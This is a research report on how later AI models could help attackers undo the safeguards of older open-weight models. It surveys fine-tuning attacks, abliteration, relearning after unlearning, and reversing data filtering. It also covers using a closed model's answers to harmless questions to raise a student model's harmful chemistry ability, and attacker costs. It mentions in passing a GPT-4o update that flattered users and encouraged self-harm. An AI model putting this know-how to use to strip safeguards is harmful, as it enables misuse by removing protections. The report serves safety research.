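# Using later AI models to undo the safeguards of older open-weight models

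## What protects a released model, and what an attacker must spend to defeat it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. These parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Developers who publish weights mostly keep the training data and training code private, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to the more familiar "open source". A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface.

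In this report, a safeguard is any property built into a model to prevent harmful use, such as a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests or a lack of the relevant knowledge. An open-weight model's safeguards are fixed at release, while the tools for removing them, including newer AI models, improve every few months. Someone attacking an older open-weight model (the target model) can use a later, more capable one (the helper model) to write training data, try out attacks, or supply skill that the attacker lacks. How much difference the helper makes depends on what protects the target and on the resources an attacker needs to defeat that protection.

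### Why nobody can patch or recall a released copy

Much of a closed model's protection comes from outside the model. The developer can screen requests and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts, and replace a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a survey by researchers from universities, companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the survey appeared.

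A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but people who have the old version don't have to install it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to ensure that every existing copy receives a safety update. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that withdrawing the download page slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. Neither measure changes copies that people have already downloaded. Content filters don't protect those copies either, because the filters are separate programs that anyone with the weights can leave switched off.

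The remaining safeguards are inside the weights, and anyone who has a copy can change those too. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on far fewer examples than the original training used. It is one of the main attractions of open weights because it lets a firm adapt a general model to its own documents, or to a language the developer neglected. A fine-tuning attack uses the same procedure to remove a safeguard from a released model or add a harmful capability.

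Tampering is the wider term. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses it for changes to a model's weights or to its internal activations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. Here the term covers such changes whatever their motive. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's safety training, as Tse and colleagues note.

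Abliteration is a form of tampering that edits a model's weights to suppress its tendency to refuse, without further training. It is already routine. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark for terrorist misuse in which abliterated models showed almost no guardrails.

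### Three safeguards, and what each leaves in the weights

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually by showing it examples of good refusals or by rewarding it for refusing. It isn't meant to change the model's knowledge, so if the training text explained something dangerous, the explanation is still in the weights, and the model has only learned a habit of withholding it. A few steps of fine-tuning can remove that habit, according to earlier work reviewed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) showed through experiments that safeguards that leave harmful knowledge in place are also open to attacks that involve no training, such as abliteration.

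**Unlearning** tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer further trains a model that has learned the unwanted material so that it performs badly on that material and as well as before on everything else. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) states the aim strictly: the model should neither show nor retain the forgotten knowledge. It also describes two ways the knowledge comes back. Relearning restores the missing knowledge through further training, often with only a few examples. In reconstruction, the model pieces the capability together from harmless knowledge that the developer had good reason to keep.

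Che and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much unlearning removes. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. Attacks that changed only the input raised this to 39% at most. Tampering attacks, however, brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%, and the researchers report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art methods. The eighth model reached only 36%, but unlearning had already badly damaged its fluency, so developers would be unlikely to release it.

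A multiple-choice score measures dangerous capability only indirectly. A model that picks the right answers may still be useless as a guide to laboratory work, and Qi and colleagues found that scores on these tests sometimes don't reflect whether a model has lost a given kind of knowledge. Even so, the score rose from chance to nearly its original level after so little training that it is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

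In **pretraining data filtering**, the developer removes hazardous text before pretraining begins, so that the model never learns it. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the web. An attacker must then teach the model the missing knowledge, because it has none to recover. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the 2025 filtering study *Deep Ignorance*, puts filtering's advantage over defences added after training at more than tenfold.

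Filtering also has limits. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but much less well for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also still use a hazardous document that someone gives it.

Most of the older models that people might now attack seem to have the weakest of these protections. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025, each from a different developer. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but some did so in only a sentence or two, and some of the passages were about later safety training rather than filtering pretraining text. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported testing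 its model, gpt-oss, against tampering. Developers may do more than they document, but a reasonable guess is that open-weight models from that year are protected by refusal training, perhaps with some light filtering.

### Counting steps, tokens and dollars

Tamper resistance is how much data, training, search and skill it takes to defeat a safeguard by tampering. Researchers mostly report the amount of training, usually in steps. A step is one update of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Some researchers count examples, tokens or money instead.

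By this measure, defences have performed poorly. In their survey, Casper and colleagues found that researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But when other teams attack, they undo ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Even among methods designed to resist tampering, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps, and the methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives several hundred steps as the state of the art. This figure applies to defences that developers add through special training methods. Filtering, discussed below, has done better.

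However, the comparison mixes examples with steps. If each step processes 32 examples, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps. A defence could therefore meet its published claim of 10,000 examples and still fail outside tests at "several hundred" steps. This difference in units may explain some of the gap between claims and outside tests.

Differences in unit can't explain all the discrepancies, because Qi and colleagues found large ones while holding the unit fixed. They re-examined two defences using the models the original teams had released. One of them, RepNoise, had reportedly kept a model refusing more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the original attack five times, varying only the random element. Under some of the original settings, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

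The second defence was TAR. In the abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Tamirisa and colleagues claim that it resists "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning; Qi and colleagues record a claim of up to 5,000. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original team's attacks, five times each. The best run of each attack raised the model's score on the biology test from chance to above 60%, close to its score before unlearning. An early version of TAR scored above 45% without any attack when the testers slightly changed the layout of the questions and read the answers in full. A later version fixed this, but it often answered innocent biology questions with gibberish and scored about 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the undefended model.

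A step count describes one attack under one set of conditions, but an attacker can try again and keep the best result. Qi and colleagues compare such measurements to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Figures for tamper resistance are much harder to compare, because studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) was built to address this problem. A rating against the tools of 2025 is also weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker with a helper model from 2027.

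Filtered models appear to resist tampering better, but the figures are disputed. *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, on models of about 7 billion parameters. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed that the number of steps an attacker needs can change without any change in what the model knows or does. They therefore reject step counts as proof that missing knowledge slows the attacker down.

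Tokens are a somewhat better unit than steps, since they measure how much text the attacker trained on. The figures above work out at 30,000 tokens per step, and a test that used short questions and answers in small batches might use a small fraction of that. Money is closer still to what an attacker cares about. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the computing for those 10,000 steps costs roughly $200. If hardware performance per dollar keeps improving by 1.4 times a year, a rate the essay takes from the research group Epoch, the same run would cost about $73 three years later. The essay also reports no known published measurement of how the cost grows with model size, so $200 is a poor guide to the cost for a model a hundred times larger.

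All these units count only training, so they also miss attacks that use none. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, people who run a model on their own machines may not need to alter its weights, because they can manipulate its inputs or internal activations with far fewer resources. A safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning could still fail against such an attack.

### Four things an attacker pays for

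Sorting an attacker's spending under four headings helps keep track of it. But nobody has measured the four separately across safeguards, and an attacker can often save on one by spending more on another.

| Cost | What it buys | Safeguard that leans on it most | What a helper model could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples of the knowledge or behaviour that the target lacks | Pretraining data filtering | It could write the examples |
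| Search | The failed attempts before a method works | Unlearning, especially versions designed to resist tampering | It could run and adjust the attempts |
| Skill | Setting up the training, noticing what went wrong, checking the result | Refusal training, so far as it leans on anything | It could write the code and explain the errors |
| Computing | Processor time for each attempt | Filtering, and any safeguard on a very large model | Little directly, though fewer attempts would go to waste |

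An attacker's total computing cost is the number of attempts multiplied by the cost of each, so 50 attempts at $200 each cost $10,000. Published estimates usually cover a single run of a method the researchers had already worked out, so they slightly understate what an attacker would spend. They also leave out wages.

Refusal training takes very little effort to defeat. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten training examples were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5. Most people who want a model without refusals won't need to do even that much, because somebody else has already done it. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools up to groups with resources like a developer's own. They stress that the tiers interact, since one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everybody below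 it. A helper model adds very little where a stripped copy is already in circulation, so its contribution has to come from targets whose safeguards still take effort to defeat.

When a model is protected by unlearning, the attacker's main difficulty seems to be finding an attack that works. The knowledge is usually still in the model, and the TAR results suggest that recovering it mainly took the right choice of attack and the patience to repeat it. An AI agent could probably take over this tedious trial and error, but experiments are needed to show how well agents do it.

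The case about skill is more speculative. The Forum essay calls engineering expertise "a fragile barrier" at a time when AI companies are openly trying to automate AI research. If a helper model can do the engineering, its author argues, tamper resistance depends only on what the attack costs to run. That seems right for an attacker who can tell whether the helper has succeeded. Someone who can't may end up with a model that complies with every request but gives wrong answers, so a helper probably reduces the skill needed by less than the argument implies.

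For the largest models, computing is the hardest of the four to reduce. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to remain concentrated among well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning them takes substantial hardware and expertise. A helper model can't supply the hardware. For small and medium-sized models, the computing cost is trivial even against the most durable safeguard. Casper and colleagues observe that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

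If that is right, the computing an attacker needs adds little to the protection that filtering gives, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. The remaining obstacle is getting the data, and Casper and colleagues leave open how far that would hold an attacker back. The raw text is often public, since developers filter it out of material collected from the web. But finding the relevant parts, separating the sound from the worthless, and turning them into something a model can learn from would normally take a person who already knows the field. A helper model that could do this work would remove the obstacle that filtering, the strongest of the three safeguards, most depends on.

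## Later models as a source of training data

An attacker can fine-tune an older model to restore knowledge that unlearning suppressed, to teach it something it never learned, or to draw out an ability it has but uses poorly. A helper model could write the training text for any of these, though the amount and quality of text needed differ a great deal between them.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to give the birth years of 1,000 obscure people and has the correct years for 800 of them. If the model learned all 1,000 in its original training and unlearning suppressed them, training on the 800 may also restore the other 200, because the suppression probably affected them all in much the same way. If the model was never trained on data about these people, the same training teaches it the 800 birth years but doesn't help with the rest, because one person's birth year can't be worked out from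 another's. If the model already gives every year correctly but in rambling answers, a few dozen examples of short, direct answers may be enough, even if they are about something else.

Restoring knowledge requires text related to the missing facts, but the text needn't contain them. Teaching facts requires text that states them correctly, and more facts require more text. Drawing out an ability requires good examples of the kind of answer the attacker wants. Real attacks may combine these methods, and experiments don't always separate them.

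### Restoring knowledge that unlearning suppressed

Model-written text was already good enough to help reverse unlearning in 2024. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open-weight model on an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel until it had memorised the passage, then used unlearning to stop it from reproducing the text. They then had GPT-4 write general facts about the main characters, without any text from the excerpt, and fine-tuned the unlearned model on those facts. The model's completions of passages became much more faithful again, especially after two of the unlearning methods.

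Hu and colleagues also tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. For relearning, they used general background text that a GPT model had written from public articles, and they made sure it didn't directly answer any test question. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92, three unlearning methods cut this to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. In these runs, unlearning had changed only a small set of added weights, and the researchers found this kind of unlearning easier to reverse than unlearning across the whole model. The grades reflect how relevant and useful GPT-4 rated an answer, so an expert might still find a highly graded answer incorrect.

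A toy experiment in the same paper suggests that text without the answers can bring them back because associations between pieces of text survive unlearning. The team trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark", and then made it unlearn them. They fine-tuned it again on text that included "Anthony" but never "Mark". The longest relearning run recovered the pair in every test when it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once. Less closely related text recovered the pair much less often, in 20% of tests for a list of women's names and 9% for gibberish.

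These experiments left open how much of a model's knowledge survives unlearning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts with a strict definition of removal. Unlearning has removed a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, only if the weights afterwards would look the same whichever year was true. Formally, if θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the correct answer, then the mutual information I(U(θ); Y), which measures how much U(θ) reveals about Y, must be zero.

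Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so they built a test around it. They split a set of independent facts in two, retrained the unlearned model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. They then calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model on those facts after the same retraining

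For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested, provided the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. A control experiment with invented people and random birth years makes it unlikely that the retraining taught the model the held-out facts. A model that had never seen these people got at most 31.2% of the held-out birth years right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

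However, when Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned a model on the same invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and easier to erase. If so, tests that use facts inserted this way may overstate how well unlearning methods remove knowledge from pretraining.

Later studies differ on how closely the training text must match the missing knowledge. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few examples from the unlearned material, or closely related to it, restored the knowledge completely, while unrelated examples restored none of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that a shared topic plays only a limited part, and its title names syntax, the form of the sentences, as the hidden driver. The experiments used different benchmarks and unlearning methods, so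 both results may hold. If sentence form matters most, the helper needs even less knowledge of the subject, because it only has to write sentences of the right form.

Relearning doesn't always work. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of five topics it had unlearned and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Such limited spillover suggests that the method had removed the knowledge, or at least hidden each piece of it separately. But the developers were testing their own method, and other teams have broken several earlier methods that were claimed to be durable.

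For most unlearned models, then, a more capable helper model adds little, because GPT-4 could already write adequate training text in 2024, and so could a person with an encyclopedia. Better helpers would matter more against a method like the one in *Unlearning That Lasts*, if that method holds up, because the attacker would have to supply most of the missing facts. Filtering those facts out of the original training data is meant to have the same effect.

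### Teaching a filtered model what it never learned

*Deep Ignorance* filtered its pretraining data in two stages. A keyword list flagged every document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the total. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The researchers also trained models on a stricter version of the data that left out every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

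The team attacked these models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered subject. They went through the collection twice, which took the 10,000 steps and roughly 300 million tokens mentioned earlier. This was the longest attack the team ran, and its length doesn't show how much training would have closed the gap.

A second test in the same study distinguishes more clearly between teaching a model new knowledge and restoring knowledge it already had. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The filtered models' scores didn't change, presumably because they had no suppressed knowledge for the text to restore.

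The researchers also tested whether filtered models could still use a document someone gives them. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts defeated every defence they tested. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. An attacker could have a helper model write the document instead, but that would mean using two models together rather than retraining one.

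Other studies of filtering found that an attacker needs much less training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of small models and then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a public archive of biomedical papers. They counted the tokens each model needed before it could predict PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. A filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens. They also tried interrupting pretraining at regular intervals to train the model away from medical text, which raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

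Glarou and Jaggi measured something different from *Deep Ignorance*, so their result does not necessarily mean that the latter's figure of 300 million tokens was far too optimistic. They used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, which is too short to cover much of medicine. The model more likely picked up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes their text easier to predict. The unfiltered comparison model was also small and briefly trained, so it was easier to match. The results on medical questions give this explanation some support. Long after the model with suppression had matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text, it was still doing worse on the questions than the model with filtering alone.

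Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also worked on medical knowledge, but removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the ratio was about one thirtieth. They found token filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a leading unlearning method. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for defenders, though the largest model in the study was very small by current standards.

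Computing cost seems to be a minor obstacle for an attacker who already has the right data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the removed sequences. Undoing the filtering this way cost more for larger models, but even at 3 billion parameters it took at most about $80 of processor time.

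Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, below the Forum essay's $200, if a suitable dataset is available. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, a stronger claim than the original study makes. Either way, the computing is cheap, which fits Casper and colleagues' warning that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

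### What it would cost to have a helper write the data

*Deep Ignorance* predicts that data will become the main bottleneck. It notes that WMDP, the collection of datasets and tests that supplied its attack documents, cost more than $200,000 to build. From this it estimates that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Truly hazardous material might be even harder to assemble, because the WMDP documents are only a fairly harmless stand-in for it.

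The table estimates how much cheaper a helper model could make this. The attack trained on each document twice, so its 300 million training tokens required only about 150 million tokens of text, or roughly 6,000 per document. Prices differ widely between models, so the table covers three prices. The last column is for an attacker who keeps only one draft in four.

| Assumed price per million tokens written | Cost if every draft is usable | Cost if one draft in four is usable |
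|---|---|---|
| $2 | $300 | $1,200 |
| $10 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| $50 | $7,500 | $30,000 |

At $10 per million tokens, writing the training data costs far more than the computing for the attack, but a private individual could easily afford it. At the highest price, with most drafts thrown away, it costs tens of thousands of dollars, as a human-made dataset might. The table excludes the cost of checking the drafts. Its estimates also apply only if the helper model would write the material, and most commercial models have safeguards against doing so.

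The helper's text can match an expert dataset in token count without having been checked for accuracy. Suppose a useful answer depends on 20 separate details and the helper gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 will be right in 67% of answers (0.98^20). At 95% accuracy per detail, this falls to 36%. Generating more text doesn't necessarily fix the problem, since the helper may repeat the same mistake in thousands of documents, which would reinforce it in the target model. Someone who knows the field could catch such errors, but that person has less need of the helper.

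An unsuccessful experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows how an attacker who relied on a multiple-choice test could mistake a dataset full of errors for an effective one. The team wanted to strengthen filtering by teaching the model false information, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat documents with deliberate errors. They expected training on these to lower the models' scores on the biology test, but it often raised them. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. On the standard version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above chance. The team used versions designed to remove such shortcuts, and the scores still rose.

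This seems to be the closest thing to a published test of model-written text on a filtered model, but the text was deliberately wrong. The fine-tuning attacks on filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, *DETER* and the protein study all used existing documents or sequences. It is still unknown whether accurate text from a capable helper model would work as well as real scientific papers.

Research on the defenders' side gives a partial answer. To make a model unlearn a subject, developers need a "forget set", a collection of text that represents the knowledge they want to remove. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared textbook-style forget sets written by GPT-4o-mini with the ones experts had assembled for WMDP. They tested two models and three unlearning methods on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and measured how much target knowledge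 each model lost and how much general ability it kept.

The researchers call the two kinds of data comparable, which is fair for cybersecurity but overstated for biosecurity. The expert set did better in nine of the twelve comparisons. In cybersecurity the gaps were mostly small, and the model-written set did far better in one case. In biosecurity the expert set did better in five of six comparisons, scoring 28.4 against 15.5 with one combination of model and method. Variety also mattered. The full procedure, which included several steps to diversify the text, gave more consistent results than simply asking the model to list key facts, which in one case caused no unlearning.

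This is decent evidence that even a small, cheap model can write text that covers the right subject. It is weaker evidence that the text is correct. A developer uses a forget set to push the model away from a whole subject, so a wrong detail does little harm as long as the passage uses the right concepts. An attacker who wants to teach a filtered model something useful needs the details to be right as well. Better helper models will probably make fewer factual errors, but it is hard to say how fast that would weaken filtering without experiments that vary the helper and keep the filtered target fixed.

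### Drawing out ability with a better teacher

One experiment did vary the helper, though on a different kind of target. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a closed model with strong safeguards could still make an open-weight model more dangerous. They collected answers to harmless scientific questions from the closed model, called the teacher, and used them to fine-tune open-weight models, called the students. They then tested the students on eight harmful tasks in a neighbouring area of chemistry.

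The team reported results as performance gap recovered, or PGR. This is the share of the gap between a weak and a strong model that an intervention closes:

PGR = (F − W) ÷ (S − W)

W is the weak model's score before fine-tuning, F is its score afterwards, and S is the strong model's score. Suppose an open-weight model scores 2 on a test and a strong model scores 6. If fine-tuning raises the open-weight model's score to 3.6, it has gained 1.6 of a possible 4 points, so the PGR is 40%. If a better teacher raises the score to 4.8, the PGR is 70%.

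PGR depends on which strong model sets the upper mark. If that model scored 8 instead of 6, the student that reached 4.8 would have recovered only 47% of the gap. PGR can also exceed 100% if the student outscores the strong model, or be negative if training makes the student worse. When the initial gap is narrow, even a small gain produces a high PGR. For example, if a student starts at 4.5 and the upper mark is 5, a gain of 0.9 points gives a PGR of 180%.

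With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B closed an average of 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own score with its safeguards bypassed, across the eight tasks. Two comparisons suggest that most of this gain came from the teacher. The students gained little or got worse when they trained on their own answers to similar questions, or on somewhat more text from open chemistry textbooks.

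The most important result for old weights came from changing the teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues kept the same student and the same set of harmless chemicals, and had successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI write the answers. In both families, each new release produced a better student. With Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B closed 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the year before that the team kept as the upper benchmark. The gap to Claude 4 Opus itself would have been larger. Even so, a fixed set of public weights became considerably more capable at harmful tasks because a company released a better closed model. Today's newest models are well beyond Claude 4 Opus, and it would be surprising if the trend had stopped there, though the study can't show how far it continues.

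Other factors mattered as well:

- **Student size.** The smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7% of its gap, the least of the four students tested. A smaller model probably starts further behind, so it may have gained more in absolute terms than the percentage suggests. On a simpler measure that counted technical keywords, a 27-billion-parameter model did worst, so the relation to size isn't tidy.
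- **Amount of data.** On some tasks the student stopped improving after about 500 examples. On others it was still improving at 10,000. An attacker can often buy better results with more data, but not always.
- **Distance between subjects.** Harmless questions from the field closest to the harmful tasks gave a PGR of 33.7%. Biology gave 16.9%, and a different branch of chemistry 11.2%.

Training on answers about biology didn't work nearly as well as training on answers about chemistry, although the style was similar. Part of the students' gain must therefore have come from the subject matter, not just from copying the teacher's confident, detailed manner. The researchers describe the process as elicitation, which implies that the students already had the ability. That is probably true in part, but the training data contained almost 10 million tokens of detailed chemistry, and the students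 may well have learned some new chemistry from it. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from existing ability and how much from new knowledge.

The teacher's safeguards gave partial protection. When the team trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers to directly harmful questions, which the safeguards would normally block, the PGR was 50.9%, compared with 33.7% for harmless questions. Restricting the attacker to harmless material therefore removed about a third of the gain, but switching to a newer teacher more than made up for that loss. A version of Claude behind an unusually strict filter refused 99.92% of the team's original harmless questions. A different set of harmless questions got through, and training on the answers produced about as much improvement as training on answers from an unguarded model.

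All of these scores come from written answers, and another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did most of the grading by comparing each answer with reference answers. In a check on four of the tasks, its preferences matched those of human specialists 88% of the time, while always preferring the longer answer would have matched them 72% of the time. When the researchers planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the grader lowered the score for only about half of them. In this kind of chemistry a single wrong detail can ruin the procedure, so a PGR of 71% doesn't mean that someone following the student's instructions would succeed 71% as often.

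The study also barely tests tamper resistance. All the students were abliterated versions that other people had already published, so the team had no refusals to overcome. As far as the paper indicates, none of the students had gone through filtering or unlearning designed to remove the relevant chemistry either. The experiment shows that better teachers can add to the capability of a model whose safeguards are already gone. A filtered student might gain much less from harmless questions in a neighbouring field, because it would lack the knowledge that the answers draw on. Or it might gain nearly as much, if most of the useful chemistry is ordinary chemistry that no sensible filter would remove. Repeating the experiment with filtered and unfiltered versions of the same student would do much to settle this. *Deep Ignorance* has already released suitable pairs of models for biology, although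 they are small and have not been trained to follow instructions.

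## Automated search for attacks that defenders did not test

By the time a developer publishes a model's weights, it has finished the safeguard and tested it against some of the attacks then known. Attackers can spend years trying to remove that safeguard. They can read the paper that describes it, try methods invented after the model's release, and fail as often as they like, because nobody monitors a copy on their own machine. They need to succeed only once, because they can save the altered model and share it. A helper model could reduce the effort of this search by running more of the attempts, or make it more effective by suggesting kinds of attack that the developer never considered.

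### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt has probability p of defeating a safeguard, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard stops 96% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who makes 50 has an 87% chance. If the price of an attempt halves, the money for 50 attempts buys 100, and the chance rises to 98%.

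The same arithmetic applies to a developer's own tests. A developer who runs ten attacks against this safeguard has about a two-in-three chance of seeing all ten fail, and could then truthfully report that the model resisted every attack tried.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula usually overestimates the attacker's chance of success. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, published in May 2026, has figures that show by how much. The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a defence called SEAM and tried up to 96 variants of abliteration on it. They counted a harmful request as a success if at least one variant produced a harmful answer.

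| Variants tried | Successful requests in the study | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 39% | 56% |
| 96 | 73% | 98% |

The observed rate falls further and further below the predicted rate because the attempts were correlated. The variants were all versions of one method, so when one failed on a request, the others were likely to fail too. For more than a quarter of the requests, all 96 failed.

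Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 20% chance that a safeguard has the weakness a family of attacks exploits. If it does, each attempt works 20% of the time, and if it doesn't, no attempt works. A single attempt again succeeds 4% of the time on average, but no number of attempts can raise the overall chance of success above 20%. An attacker who has failed 30 times with this family would do better to try a different kind of attack. A helper model could therefore add a great deal by supplying many different kinds, but would add little if it only repeated the same one.

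Correlation also helps the attacker, because a variant that works on one request tends to work on others, so the attacker has to search only once. When the researchers picked the best variant using a separate set of requests, that one variant succeeded on 58% of the test requests, compared with 39% for 20 variants chosen at random.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. The study used another AI model to judge the answers. If such a judge mistakes 1% of failures for successes, and its errors are independent, then 96 failed attempts have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success. The errors are probably correlated too, so the true effect should be much smaller. Even so, the 58% from a single variant is more reliable than the 73% from the best of 96.

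### Searching over the settings of known attacks

The simplest kind of automated search uses ordinary optimisation software rather than a helper model. The software tries one combination of settings for a fine-tuning attack, records the result and uses it to choose the next combination. *TamperBench* applied this kind of search to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The researchers tested each model against nine forms of tampering, two of which were fine-tuning on harmless data, and ran 40 trials for every pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials.

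They scored the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. To limit how much general ability an attack could destroy, they counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search could find attacks that made a model comply with every request but left it able to give little useful help. When the researchers searched only for the highest harmfulness score, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

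All 21 models had at least one effective attack within the limit. The strongest attack on each raised its harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. A few models already had high scores before tampering, so the attacks account for less of their final scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, started at 0.64.

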